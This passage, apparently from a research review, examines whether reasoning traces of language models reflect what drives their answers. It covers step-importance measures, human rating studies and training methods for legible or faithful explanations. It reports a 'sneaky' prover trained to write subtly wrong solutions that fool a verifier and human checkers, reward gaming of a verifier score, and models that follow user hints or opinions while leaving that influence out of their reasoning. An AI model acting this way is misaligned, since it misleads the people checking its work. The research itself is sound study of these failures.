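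This supports the general claim of Levy and colleagues' paper without depending on single deletions or on participants' guesses. People can agree closely on how the parts of a text connect even when the measured influences don't follow that structure. The main weakness is that attention-blocking results agree only weakly with those from resampling, so part of the mismatch may come from the measurement.

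### The text as the model's memory

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up without new experiments, offers an explanation for readers' failure. Anything a model carries from one token to the next must be recomputable from the text so far, so the written steps are its only lasting memory. The paper compares this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add only one word each time. You might do several calculations in your head and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that only you understand.

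Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which a fixed rule produces each number from the ones before it. A program that needs the 42 can write down the earlier numbers and read them back to compute it, but the list doesn't show the rule. The program could also add ten to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract ten at the end. A reader who took those numbers at face value would misunderstand them.

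The point about memory is sound, and it explains how a trace can be useful to the model but incomplete for a reader. The evidence for private meanings is much weaker. The low scores on the deletion test could occur without them, since repetition and near-ties would mislead readers even if the model used every word in its ordinary sense. Lanham and colleagues also found that rewording the start of a trace hardly affected accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code, at least for the model they tested in 2023.

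### Importance as a change in the odds

Du and colleagues avoid several of the problems with the deletion test by measuring effects on the final answer and by sampling many continuations. Let s be the question together with the steps so far, and a the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model ends at a particular answer when it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same chance once it has added a. The step's advantage is the difference:

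$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The particular answer is usually the one the original trace reached, whether or not it is correct. To estimate each chance, the researchers had the model continue 50 times from every point in the trace and counted how often it reached that answer.

In the main example, a model works on a competition geometry problem and repeatedly checks its work. At step 220 it writes that perhaps "I made an error in the problem setup". This has no effect on the chance of reaching its final answer, which is correct. At step 305 it writes, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." The model had misplaced or omitted a minus sign, and this step leads it to find the mistake. The chance of reaching the final answer rises from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

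Du and colleagues say that readers can't tell from the text alone which of the two steps mattered more, which is a slight overstatement. The later check raises a specific suspicion, and a reader with the whole trace can see whether a check found anything. But many specific suspicions in traces turn out to be unfounded, so the wording is at best a weak clue.

With only fifty continuations per estimate, the difference between two estimates can easily be wrong by 0.1 through chance alone, and a trace may contain hundreds of steps. The researchers therefore pooled neighbouring points. They looked for places where the chance of reaching the answer moved from one steady level to another, and called a step *consequential* if there was at least a 95% probability that the level changed by more than 0.1 at exactly that step.

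To check this method, the researchers split the continuations in half and repeated the analysis on each half. Between 97% and 99% of the steps that looked consequential in one half also did in the other. When they compared neighbouring points without pooling, only 10% to 36% did. Because the method is cautious, it found only about half of the jumps of 0.15 in simulations. It also often attributes a gradual increase to a single step.

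### How few steps are consequential

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 180 problems from six mathematics collections. About 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential, and about 0.5% were with its long reasoning mode turned on. Almost all responses to the hardest competition problems had at least one consequential step, but fewer responses to easy collections such as GSM8K did. This is consistent with the concern that Levy and colleagues' easy problems gave readers few consequential steps to find.

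In correct responses, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were generally the most likely to matter. In incorrect responses, the step most likely to matter was often the one that stated the final answer. The smallest model, with its reasoning mode off, seems to have often made up a wrong answer at the end instead of reaching it through earlier steps.

Many successful traces have no dramatic turning point. In 24% of the smallest model's responses with reasoning mode off, and 61% with it on, the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every point. Most of the improvement came from problems the model was likely to solve from its first step, not from recoveries partway through.

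Du and colleagues also applied this measurement to the hint test. They gave the smallest model, in reasoning mode, 100 stories in which most online readers thought the author had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained a consequential step. In one example, the model was almost certain to side with the expert from the start, so even the steps that discussed the expert's opinion had an advantage close to zero. The standard hint test would count this trace as faithful because it mentions the hint, but a reader looking for the sentence that swayed the model would find none, because the hint had swayed it before the first step.

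### Models as readers

Du and colleagues tested whether readers can tell from the text which steps are consequential, using language models as the readers. Each model saw the question, the full response and one step, and estimated that step's advantage. The researchers ranked the steps by these estimates and scored the ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to 1 if nearly all the consequential steps come at the top. A random order scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential.

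Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels come from noisy estimates. When the researchers used half of the continuations to predict labels from the other half, the score was about 0.6, which they treat as the ceiling. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, more than three times the chance level but about a ninth of the ceiling. Asking judges to estimate the probability before and after each step, then subtracting, did no better than a random order.

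The researchers also trained critics, which are versions of the same models that learned from measured examples. Two of them scored about 0.25 over all responses, but the results depended heavily on whether the response was right:

| Result for trained critics | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Approximate ceiling | 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Share of their top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |

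A developer who inspected only the few steps that a critic ranked highest would usually find a decisive step in a failed response, but seldom in a successful one. Part of the critic's success on failed responses may come from learning to pick the step that states the answer, if that step is often the decisive one. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than the insights behind a correct solution.

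Larger critics were hardly better than small ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the text of correct responses contains little usable information about advantage. A shortage of training data could also explain this, since the five collections used for training contained only 150 problems in total. The untrained judges improved with size, from 0.021 for the smallest to 0.065 for the best. None had more than 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do considerably better.

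The study also used models as judges, so its results aren't direct evidence about people. The models that wrote the traces were small, and apart from the 100 moral stories, every problem was a math problem with a single correct answer. The results were similar when the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the traces. In reasoning mode, which is closer to how people now use these models, the researchers tested the critics only on traces by the smallest model. The critics scored 0.037 to 0.066 on those traces, against a lower ceiling of about 0.3.

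### Necessary steps with no advantage

A judge can understand the reasoning perfectly and still score badly on this test. In the pen trace, the total of £54 depends on the step "The discount is £6." Suppose that a model which has noticed the 10% discount always works out the £6 and reaches £54. The chance of £54 is then 1 both before and after the step, so the step's advantage is zero, even though the step is logically necessary and changing the £6 to £5 might well change the total.

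Du and colleagues give a similar example, in which a strong model evaluates a logical expression and has to work out each part on the way. They don't regard the zero as a fault, because the step adds nothing to what one could already predict about the answer. Bogdan and colleagues similarly distinguish plans from the predetermined calculations that follow from them.

The comparison behind the number makes the difference. Advantage compares a step with whatever the model would typically have written at that point, which includes the step itself. One could instead compare it only with the alternatives. Du and colleagues prove that this second quantity, which they call leave-one-out advantage, follows from the first:

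$$A_{\text{LOO}}(s,a)=\frac{A(s,a)}{1-\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here π(a | s) is the chance that the model writes step a at that point. Suppose it writes the £6 step 90% of the time and then always reaches £54. When it writes something else, it reaches £54 only 20% of the time. Before the step, the chance of £54 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Afterwards it is 1, so the advantage is 0.08, too small to count as consequential. The leave-one-out advantage is 0.08/0.1, or 0.8, which makes the same step look decisive. If the model always writes the step, the formula gives 0/0, because there are no alternatives to compare. The researchers did not test this version because it requires deciding when two differently worded steps count as the same.

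Advantage therefore depends on the model as well as on the text. If a weak model finds the right idea in one attempt out of ten, its answer may depend on a single sentence. If a strong model wrote the same trace, that sentence might have no advantage, because the strong model would have found the idea every time. A reader can't tell these cases apart without knowing how good the model is at the problem.

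Researchers who ask people to find the important steps should say what they mean by important. If they mean the steps that the conclusion rests on, the answer is in the text, and the high agreement between Lee and colleagues' annotators suggests that trained readers can find it. If they mean the steps that made the answer more likely, readers need to know what else the model might have written. Du and colleagues' judges saw one response and no record of how often the model reached that answer, and Levy and colleagues' participants saw only the opening words of one alternative sentence. Researchers could easily test whether readers read traces badly or lack the information they need by showing them several of the model's other attempts at the same problem.

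## What human ratings and preferences measure

Levy and colleagues could mark participants' answers in their sentence-deletion test right or wrong because they had already measured which steps mattered. Other studies ask readers only for their opinion of a trace. For example, in *SketchThinker-R1*, Zhang, Zhou and Zheng (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images to reason in short numbered notes, which cut the length of its reasoning by more than 64%. To check whether the notes were easier to interpret, they had five people score 20 pairs of traces from 0 to 5. The notes averaged 4.25 and ordinary reasoning 3.95. An autorater also gave the notes higher scores, 4.33 to 4.12. Nobody had to use a trace to complete a task, so the scores can't show whether a reader misunderstood one.

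### One hundred people rate four kinds of trace

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a larger study with separate ratings for predictability, comprehensibility, interpretability and faithfulness. The questions were about events that overlap in time. One question lists a man's jobs and asks who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

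The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed each group of 25 one kind of trace:

- DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning
- a summary of that reasoning in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's reasoning and answer
- a short, correct trace that a program assembled by naming the time relation (here, "during") and quoting the relevant fact

Everyone read the same five questions and rated six statements about each trace from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they rated how demanding the task had been.

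| What people rated | R1's reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate what came next | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
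| Found it consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but a median of whole-number ratings would be a whole number or end in .5, so they are probably averages.

Participants rated the statement that they "could anticipate the next steps or conclusions" from what came before, but they did not have to predict anything. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes the same study in more detail. Participants saw the facts, the question, the model's answer and then the reasoning, so they knew the conclusion before they read the first step. A high rating therefore means that the steps seemed natural to someone who already knew the conclusion.

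One of the two statements about faithfulness is about gaps in the reasoning, which is close to coverage. The other is about agreement with the given facts, which Lee and Hockenmaier call groundedness. Neither is about the model, so a reader can judge both from the text without knowing how the model reached its answer.

The statement about understanding why the model reached its conclusion comes closest to faithfulness. Readers gave the program's traces the highest score on it, 4.86, even though no model wrote them. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, ratings like these measure plausibility.

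Readers also rated each kind of text nearly the same on all six statements. R1's reasoning scored between 3.31 and 3.48, and GPT-4o-mini's explanations between 4.26 and 4.29. Ratings differed much more between kinds of text, with R1's reasoning at least 1.1 points below the program's traces on every statement. People probably formed one overall impression and used it to rate all six statements, much as Pathak and colleagues' autorater gave nearly the same marks for three different criteria.

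The study used only five questions, with 25 raters for each kind of trace, so one or two unusually confusing R1 traces could have lowered R1's scores considerably. The four kinds of trace also differ in length and style, and the ratings don't show which of the two differences readers disliked. Some of the statistics are hard to reconcile. The average mental demand was 4.65 for R1's reasoning and 2.87 for the summaries, yet the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

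### What readers like and what trains a model

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of trace. R1's reasoning, which readers rated lowest, produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's traces, which readers rated highest, did worst.

In a related experiment with smaller models and three datasets, correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. Results varied widely by dataset. For one Llama model, the researchers report wrong answers after correct traces in 5.5% of cases on a set of simple reasoning exercises and in 94.8% on a set of real search queries. They also trained models on deliberately wrong traces paired with right answers. On the questions about overlapping events, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached 63.9% accuracy, compared with 52.9% with correct traces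 and 60.3% with no traces. On the search queries, correct traces did better than wrong ones.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose training traces and explanations for users separately, which seems sensible. The raters judged how easy a text was to follow, and a text can be tiring to read but still make good training material, so the mismatch doesn't show that they made a mistake. It does mean that people's ratings can't replace a test of whether a trace is useful to a model.

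### Six formats for the same answer

Lim and colleagues collected both opinions and performance data from the 50 people who had agreed so little on which step was key. GPT-5 had answered school maths problems, logic puzzles and questions that require facts from several documents, answering each one in six formats. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that it answered correctly in all six. They then inserted one error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, into each of 42 traces.

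For the error test, each person saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. They had to point to the faulty step or say there was none. Reporting an error in a correct trace counted as a false alarm. For a different problem, people also rated how easy each format was to understand, and at the end they named their favourite format.

| Format | Favourite of | False alarms | Errors located | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
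|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Majority vote of several chains | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan first, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| General template, then applied | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

More people chose the plan-first format than any other, but they did much better at finding errors in plain step-by-step traces.

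These percentages come from very few judgements. The plan-first format won by 13 people to 11. Each person judged one version of each format, so no format had more than 50 judgements, divided between correct and faulty traces. The false-alarm rates are consistent with 2 mistakes in 26 correct traces for the plain format and 5 in 26 for the plan-first format, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in locating errors is more convincing, apparently 21 of 22 against 12 of 21.

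The researchers also did not test every format for errors on the same kinds of questions. On the questions about documents, they put errors only into the template format and the one that solves smaller problems in order, so the other four formats' figures for locating errors come entirely from maths and logic. People could also spot an error by remembering a correct version of the same problem, which a user with only one trace could not do. The researchers recruited everyone through class announcements at their own university, so the results may not apply to other readers.

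Lim and colleagues write that stated preference "diverges sharply" from accuracy, but some of their readers' judgments matched the results. The plain format had the highest rating for ease of understanding as well as the best results on errors. In the final survey, 13 people said that errors were easiest to locate in the format with smaller problems, and 10 chose the plain format. People did locate the most errors in those two formats, so readers seem to have judged this point fairly well, even though their overall favourite was a poor guide to accuracy.

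Preferences were a weaker guide to traceability. Eighteen people chose the plain format as the easiest to trace, more than chose any other. But when participants had to pick the step that introduced an important supporting fact, rule or check, their agreement on that format was 0.07, barely above chance. Several steps could fit that description, so the disagreement doesn't prove that anyone was wrong. It suggests that people can find a trace easy to follow and still disagree about what its conclusion depends on.

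Marking the structure more clearly did not solve this. In the plan-first format, which separates the plan from its execution, 60% of responses identified any change of approach, compared with 58% in the plain format. Agreement on the key step was lower in the plan-first format (0.26 versus 0.30).

### Ratings compared with predictions

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected ratings and predictions from the same 32 undergraduates, who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of the two models being explained classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census-style records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Neither model wrote its own explanations.

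In the first test, participants studied 16 examples of a model's decisions and predicted its decisions on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the second test, participants saw one input with the model's decision and predicted its decision on an edited version, first without an explanation of the original decision and then with one. The researchers balanced the inputs by whether the model was right, so participants could not do well just by knowing the correct label.

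Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. Only two of the 20 comparisons in their main results were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME, which lists the features that most influenced a decision, raised readers' accuracy at predicting the income model's answers by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations based on a similar known case raised their accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points.

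Participants also rated how well the explanations showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped participants guess the model's answers on edited inputs. The kind of explanation that combined the other four received some of the highest ratings, but it did not clearly improve participants' guesses.

These results are very uncertain. The combined explanation raised accuracy on edited inputs by 7.4 points, with a margin of error of 9.4, so it may well have helped. A study this noisy could also miss a moderate link between ratings and usefulness. The finding of no link is more believable because Chen and colleagues later found almost no correlation between plausibility and prediction accuracy for explanations that language models wrote.

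### Preferences that change with the task

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that people's preferences between explanations can depend on the task they are doing. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals, each with a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Its explanation showed four similar plates for half of the meals and listed the main ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

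In one experiment, people saw a meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar plates. In another, people saw the AI's recommendation and made their own decision about the meal. They trusted and preferred the explanations that listed ingredients, yet they recognised the AI's errors better when they saw similar plates.

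A designer who asked users of the finished system which explanation they preferred would therefore have chosen the one that protected them less from mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when its explanations were misleading as when they were truthful and revealed the bias.

The results from Buçinca and colleagues also suggest that high simulatability with attentive volunteers could overstate how much an explanation helps busy users. Someone who has to predict an AI's answer must pay attention to its explanation, but someone using the AI to decide what to eat can ignore it. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people usually avoid mental effort when they can, even in serious settings such as medical diagnosis. Prediction tests are still preferable to ratings, because a prediction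 can be checked against what the model does.

### More trust without better judgement

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on how traces affect people's trust and how they judge their own work. The researchers gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and chose problems on which the AI was right half the time. Everyone had to consult the AI at least once per problem. One group saw only its answer, another saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning first and could then press a button to reveal the answer. Afterwards, the researchers asked people how many of the ten problems they thought they had solved.

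| What people saw | Problems solved | Problems they thought they had solved | Overestimate | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 3.83 |
| Full reasoning first | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 3.80 |

People who saw the full reasoning solved fewer problems than the others but thought they had done just as well, so they overestimated their scores by more. Within each of the three groups, estimated and actual scores were barely correlated (0.07 to 0.10), even though the researchers had offered a bonus for an accurate estimate.

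The reasoning alone may not explain the lower scores. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b because GPT-5, which the other two groups used, shows only summaries of its reasoning. The two models got the same number of these problems right, but their writing styles or mistakes may have differed. Also, only the group with full traces had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would make the lower scores more striking, but the experiment did not test the button's effect separately.

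The comparison between summaries and bare answers is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer without pressing a button. The summaries raised trust by 0.22 points and made no detectable difference to scores. The added trust was unhelpful when the AI was wrong half the time, though it might lead people to better decisions with a much more accurate AI. A trust rating alone can't show whether added trust is helping.

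People solving logic problems reported about the same workload with full reasoning as with bare answers (45.2 and 43.9 on a 100-point scale). Bhambri and colleagues' raters, by contrast, found R1's reasoning very demanding, but they had to assess the reasoning itself, while the people solving problems could skim it. About 35% of the group with full traces said they mainly took their answers from the AI, compared with 27.5% of the group with summaries. Effort ratings may therefore be a poor measure of how hard a trace is to check if most people don't check it.

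People who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their thinking tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18).

### The case for clarity

Researchers who use ratings can reply that clarity is valuable in itself, since an explanation doesn't help readers who can't follow it, however accurately it describes the model. A doctor with two minutes to check a diagnosis may get more from a readable summary than from pages of R1's reasoning. Readers can also report that an explanation lost them without having access to the model's internal workings.

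This reply is right that readers must at least be able to follow an explanation. Lim and colleagues' results give it some support, since people found the most errors in the format they rated easiest to understand. A low rating is more informative than a high one, because if most readers say they can't follow a trace, they probably can't use it to check the answer.

A high rating is much weaker evidence, because people can follow a text easily and still learn nothing true about the model from it. The program's traces show how much ease of reading and accuracy about the model can differ. Rewriting a model's reasoning can also make it easier to follow without making it more accurate. GPT-4o-mini's summaries of R1's reasoning raised the rating for understanding why the model reached its conclusion from 3.31 to 4.53, but they could only select from that reasoning or add to it. If R1 had left out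 the real reason for an answer, a faithful summary would have left it out too, and readers would have been more confident that they understood.

Researchers should require an explanation to be clear before they test it further. Once readers can follow two explanations, the difference between clarity ratings of 4.3 and 4.8 is a poor reason to prefer one as an account of the model.

### Tasks to run alongside ratings

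Ratings work well for questions about the reader's experience. They can identify where people get lost, compare the effort that different layouts require, and check whether an autorater's marks for legibility match what people find readable. Emmons and colleagues' main test of their autorater had no human readers, so a rating study would fill a real gap there. Preferences are also useful to a product designer, because people may not read an explanation they dislike. Claims about anything beyond the reader's experience need a task with a right answer:

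| What people say in a rating | A task that would test it |
|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next step | Stop the trace partway and have readers choose what the model writes next |
| I understand why the model gave this answer | Have readers predict its answers to changed questions, with and without the explanation |
| I can trace the conclusion | Have readers mark the earlier steps that a conclusion rests on |
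| There are no gaps | Remove a necessary step from some traces and see whether readers notice |
| The reasoning agrees with the facts | Put an error into some traces and count both missed errors and false alarms |
| I trust the model | Have people make decisions with a model that is sometimes wrong, and count when they follow it |

A model may continue the same trace in several ways, so for the next-step task, researchers could have it continue from the same point 100 times, then ask readers which of four possible steps it wrote most often. A second group would see only the question, and their accuracy would show how much readers could guess without the trace. Unlike Bhambri and colleagues' participants, readers would have to make a prediction before they saw the conclusion.

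These tasks should use the same traces and readers as the ratings, so that researchers could check whether the traces people rate as clear are the ones they use correctly, instead of comparing averages for a few formats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 8% and 21%, a study would also need about 110 judgements of correct traces for each format, more than four times as many as Lim and colleagues appear to have had.

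The last task in the table matters most for a system that people will rely on. In a study of that task, the model should make mistakes about as often as it does in real use, and people should be free to ignore the explanation. The study should also include a group that sees only the model's answers. Fernandes and colleagues needed such a group to find that the summaries raised trust without raising scores.

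## Training models to give explanations that score well

A developer who can score explanations can also train a model to get higher scores. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, even if the explanations do not describe the model any better. It therefore matters who or what judges the explanations, and whether the researchers later check a measure they did not reward.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

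Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school maths problems. They first used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

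The researchers paid 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds for each. People were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained for correctness than on those from the starting model. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors.

To fix this, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its training compute. Each round has two stages:

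1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover plays one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly.

The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If the average is 0.5 and a solution scores 1.3, a helpful prover gets 0.8 if the solution is correct and −0.8 if it isn't. These rewards are reversed for a sneaky prover. Any solution that doesn't beat the average gets −1. The sneaky solutions then go into the verifier's next training set, so tricks that fooled the verifier once tend to stop working.

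By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they judged the starting model's, and the prover's own accuracy had risen about half as much as it does with correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". The solutions also became easier to trace. For a problem in which Aliya is 3 and Shawna is three times as old, the starting model wrote only that Shawna is 3² = 9. After five rounds, the solution stated both facts before multiplying.

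The human results rest on 15,983 judgements, but people may not have judged the same mix of problems in every round. For each round, the researchers left out the problems that the prover always or never solved in 128 attempts, about a third of the total, and this set presumably changed as the prover improved.

In one sneaky solution, the prover divided 1,150 square feet by 400 per gallon of paint, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, and concluded that four gallons were needed instead of three. The rest of the solution follows from that error. People seemed to miss more of these errors in later rounds, but the evidence for this is weaker still. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

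The reward also had to depend on whether the answer was correct. In a variant that rewarded only the verifier's score, the prover learned to write wrong solutions that early verifiers scored highly, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Solutions were hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover or ten thousand times smaller.

This training makes it easier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish this from explaining how the prover reasoned, which their reward doesn't measure. They also suggest having a second model rewrite the solution for readers, which would widen the gap between the text and the prover's reasoning because the text would come from a model that didn't solve the problem. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, train such a "translator" so that developers can train the solver for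 accuracy alone.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the next answer

Hase and Potts reward a chain of thought for what it lets a predictor do. Their method, counterfactual simulation training, has five steps. The researchers carry out the first step once and repeat the other four for up to six rounds:

1. Pair each question with a changed version. In the main experiments the original contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the changed version doesn't. In others, a language model writes a related question.
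2. Have the explained model reason about and answer both.
3. Show a predictor the original question, reasoning and answer, and ask it to predict the answer to the changed version. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. Have the explained model rewrite reasoning that failed, with up to ten attempts to satisfy the predictor.
5. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

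The aim is for the model to report a cue's influence, and it may go on following the cue. For the cue tests, the researchers score the predictor by the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the predictor identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it labels as uninfluenced. A predictor that never labels an answer as cue-influenced has a recall of zero, and so a G-mean of zero, no matter how rarely cues influence answers.

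For gpt-oss-120b, training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. Asking for better explanations helped less. Describing the test in Qwen3-235B's prompt raised its G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 after training. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, trained on general exam questions, also improved by 28 to 47 points on the new subjects of science, medicine and everyday ethics.

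In one of the ethics questions, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. gpt-oss-120b answers yes without that remark, but with it the model answers no, both before and after training. After training, the model first argues for yes in its reasoning, then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Hase and Potts write that the reasoning before training did not mention the user's opinion, but their transcript shows that it did, without saying that the opinion decided the answer. A test that only looks for a mention of the hint would have missed this omission, which the prediction test detected.

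### Where the gains were small or absent

With questions written by a language model, training improved predictions by only about 2 points, and the gain was not always due to better reasoning. On everyday ethics and law, a predictor that saw only the original answer also improved, so the answers had become easier to predict. On the general exam questions, predictions got slightly worse.

Training also helped less on cues that argue against an option, such as the comment "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on cues that recommend an option. The model had fitted the training examples perfectly, so it had learned those examples without learning the general skill.

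In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue in the changed question instead of the original. The model then had to guess in advance which cue to discuss, and its guesses were of little use. Hase and Potts suggest that this difficulty may also explain the small gains on general questions, where the model can't know which features of its reasoning will matter next. Training on cues didn't help with those questions. Users often want to apply an explanation to a case that nobody has yet described to the model.

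### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a wider range of behaviour. After a surprising response, they asked the model whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. They found the right answer by making the edit and sampling new responses, and discarded edits that changed the behaviour's rate by more than 15 but less than 50 percentage points.

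Qwen3-8B was trained on edits chosen by Claude Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on edits it had chosen while investigating itself, so the larger model can't have improved by copying a stronger one. Both models improved on new behaviours from ordinary conversations, on conversations from an automated tool that provokes bad behaviour, and on hint questions, which the training had not included. Improvement on all three is better evidence of a general skill than improvement on new hints alone.

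But the trained models did not clearly outperform Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations with no special training. On the new behaviours, their scores differed by at most 0.03 on a measure of how often a true claim ranks above a false one. Models also predicted their own behaviour no better than other models trained on the same examples did. Together, these results suggest that the training taught facts about behaviour that any capable model could learn.

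A yes-or-no prediction is also less useful than an explanation, because the user has to think of the edit first and could then simply try it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained the models to write full explanations too. When the larger model was asked why it had given an answer, training raised its accuracy at saying whether a hint was responsible from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model did not improve. On other behaviours, the models learned the style of a well-researched explanation more reliably than they learned to be correct. Their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about edits were often wrong.

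### Which version of the model an explanation describes

Training on explanations can also change the answers they are supposed to describe. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a trained model describes its current behaviour or the behaviour it had when the researchers collected the training examples. They asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change without a cue, and trained it with two terms:

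$$\text{loss}=\text{explanation error}+\lambda\times\text{change in behaviour}$$

The first term penalises explanations that don't match the original model's behaviour. The second, with weight λ, penalises answers that differ from the original model's.

With λ at 1, behaviour still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on hinted exam questions, 82% on personal disputes and 63% on whether to refuse a request. With λ at 0, behaviour drifted further, and the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

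When explanations match the model's new behaviour, the explanations may have followed the behaviour, or the behaviour may have shifted to fit the explanations. Another experiment helps to distinguish these possibilities. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions without any explanations. The model then correctly described how removing the hint would change its answer 90.5% of the time, while a model that had not seen the nonsense questions predicted these changes only at chance. The new behaviour came from separate training, so the explanations must have followed it.

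The match can also hold when the training examples are poor. Qwen was trained only on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour, which agreed with its own 53% of the time. It still described its own behaviour better than Llama's, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. All of these explanations answer a fixed question about one marked cue, so it isn't clear whether the effect extends to a model that has to find the cause itself.

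### Reasoning that matches a tool call

*R2IF* applies a combined reward to function calling, in which a model turns a request into a command for another program. A weather tool might require a place as "City, State", for example, so a request about San Francisco needs "CA" added. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R2IF*, add up three rewards:

- **Correctness:** 3 points if the format and the call are exactly right, and 0 otherwise.
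- **Usefulness:** the success rate of a small student model that continues from the reasoning, minus its success rate without it.
- **Match to a reference:** for each parameter, the average of three scores. Two measure how closely the reasoning resembles a written account of the required format and of the change to the user's wording. The third records whether the call includes the parameter.

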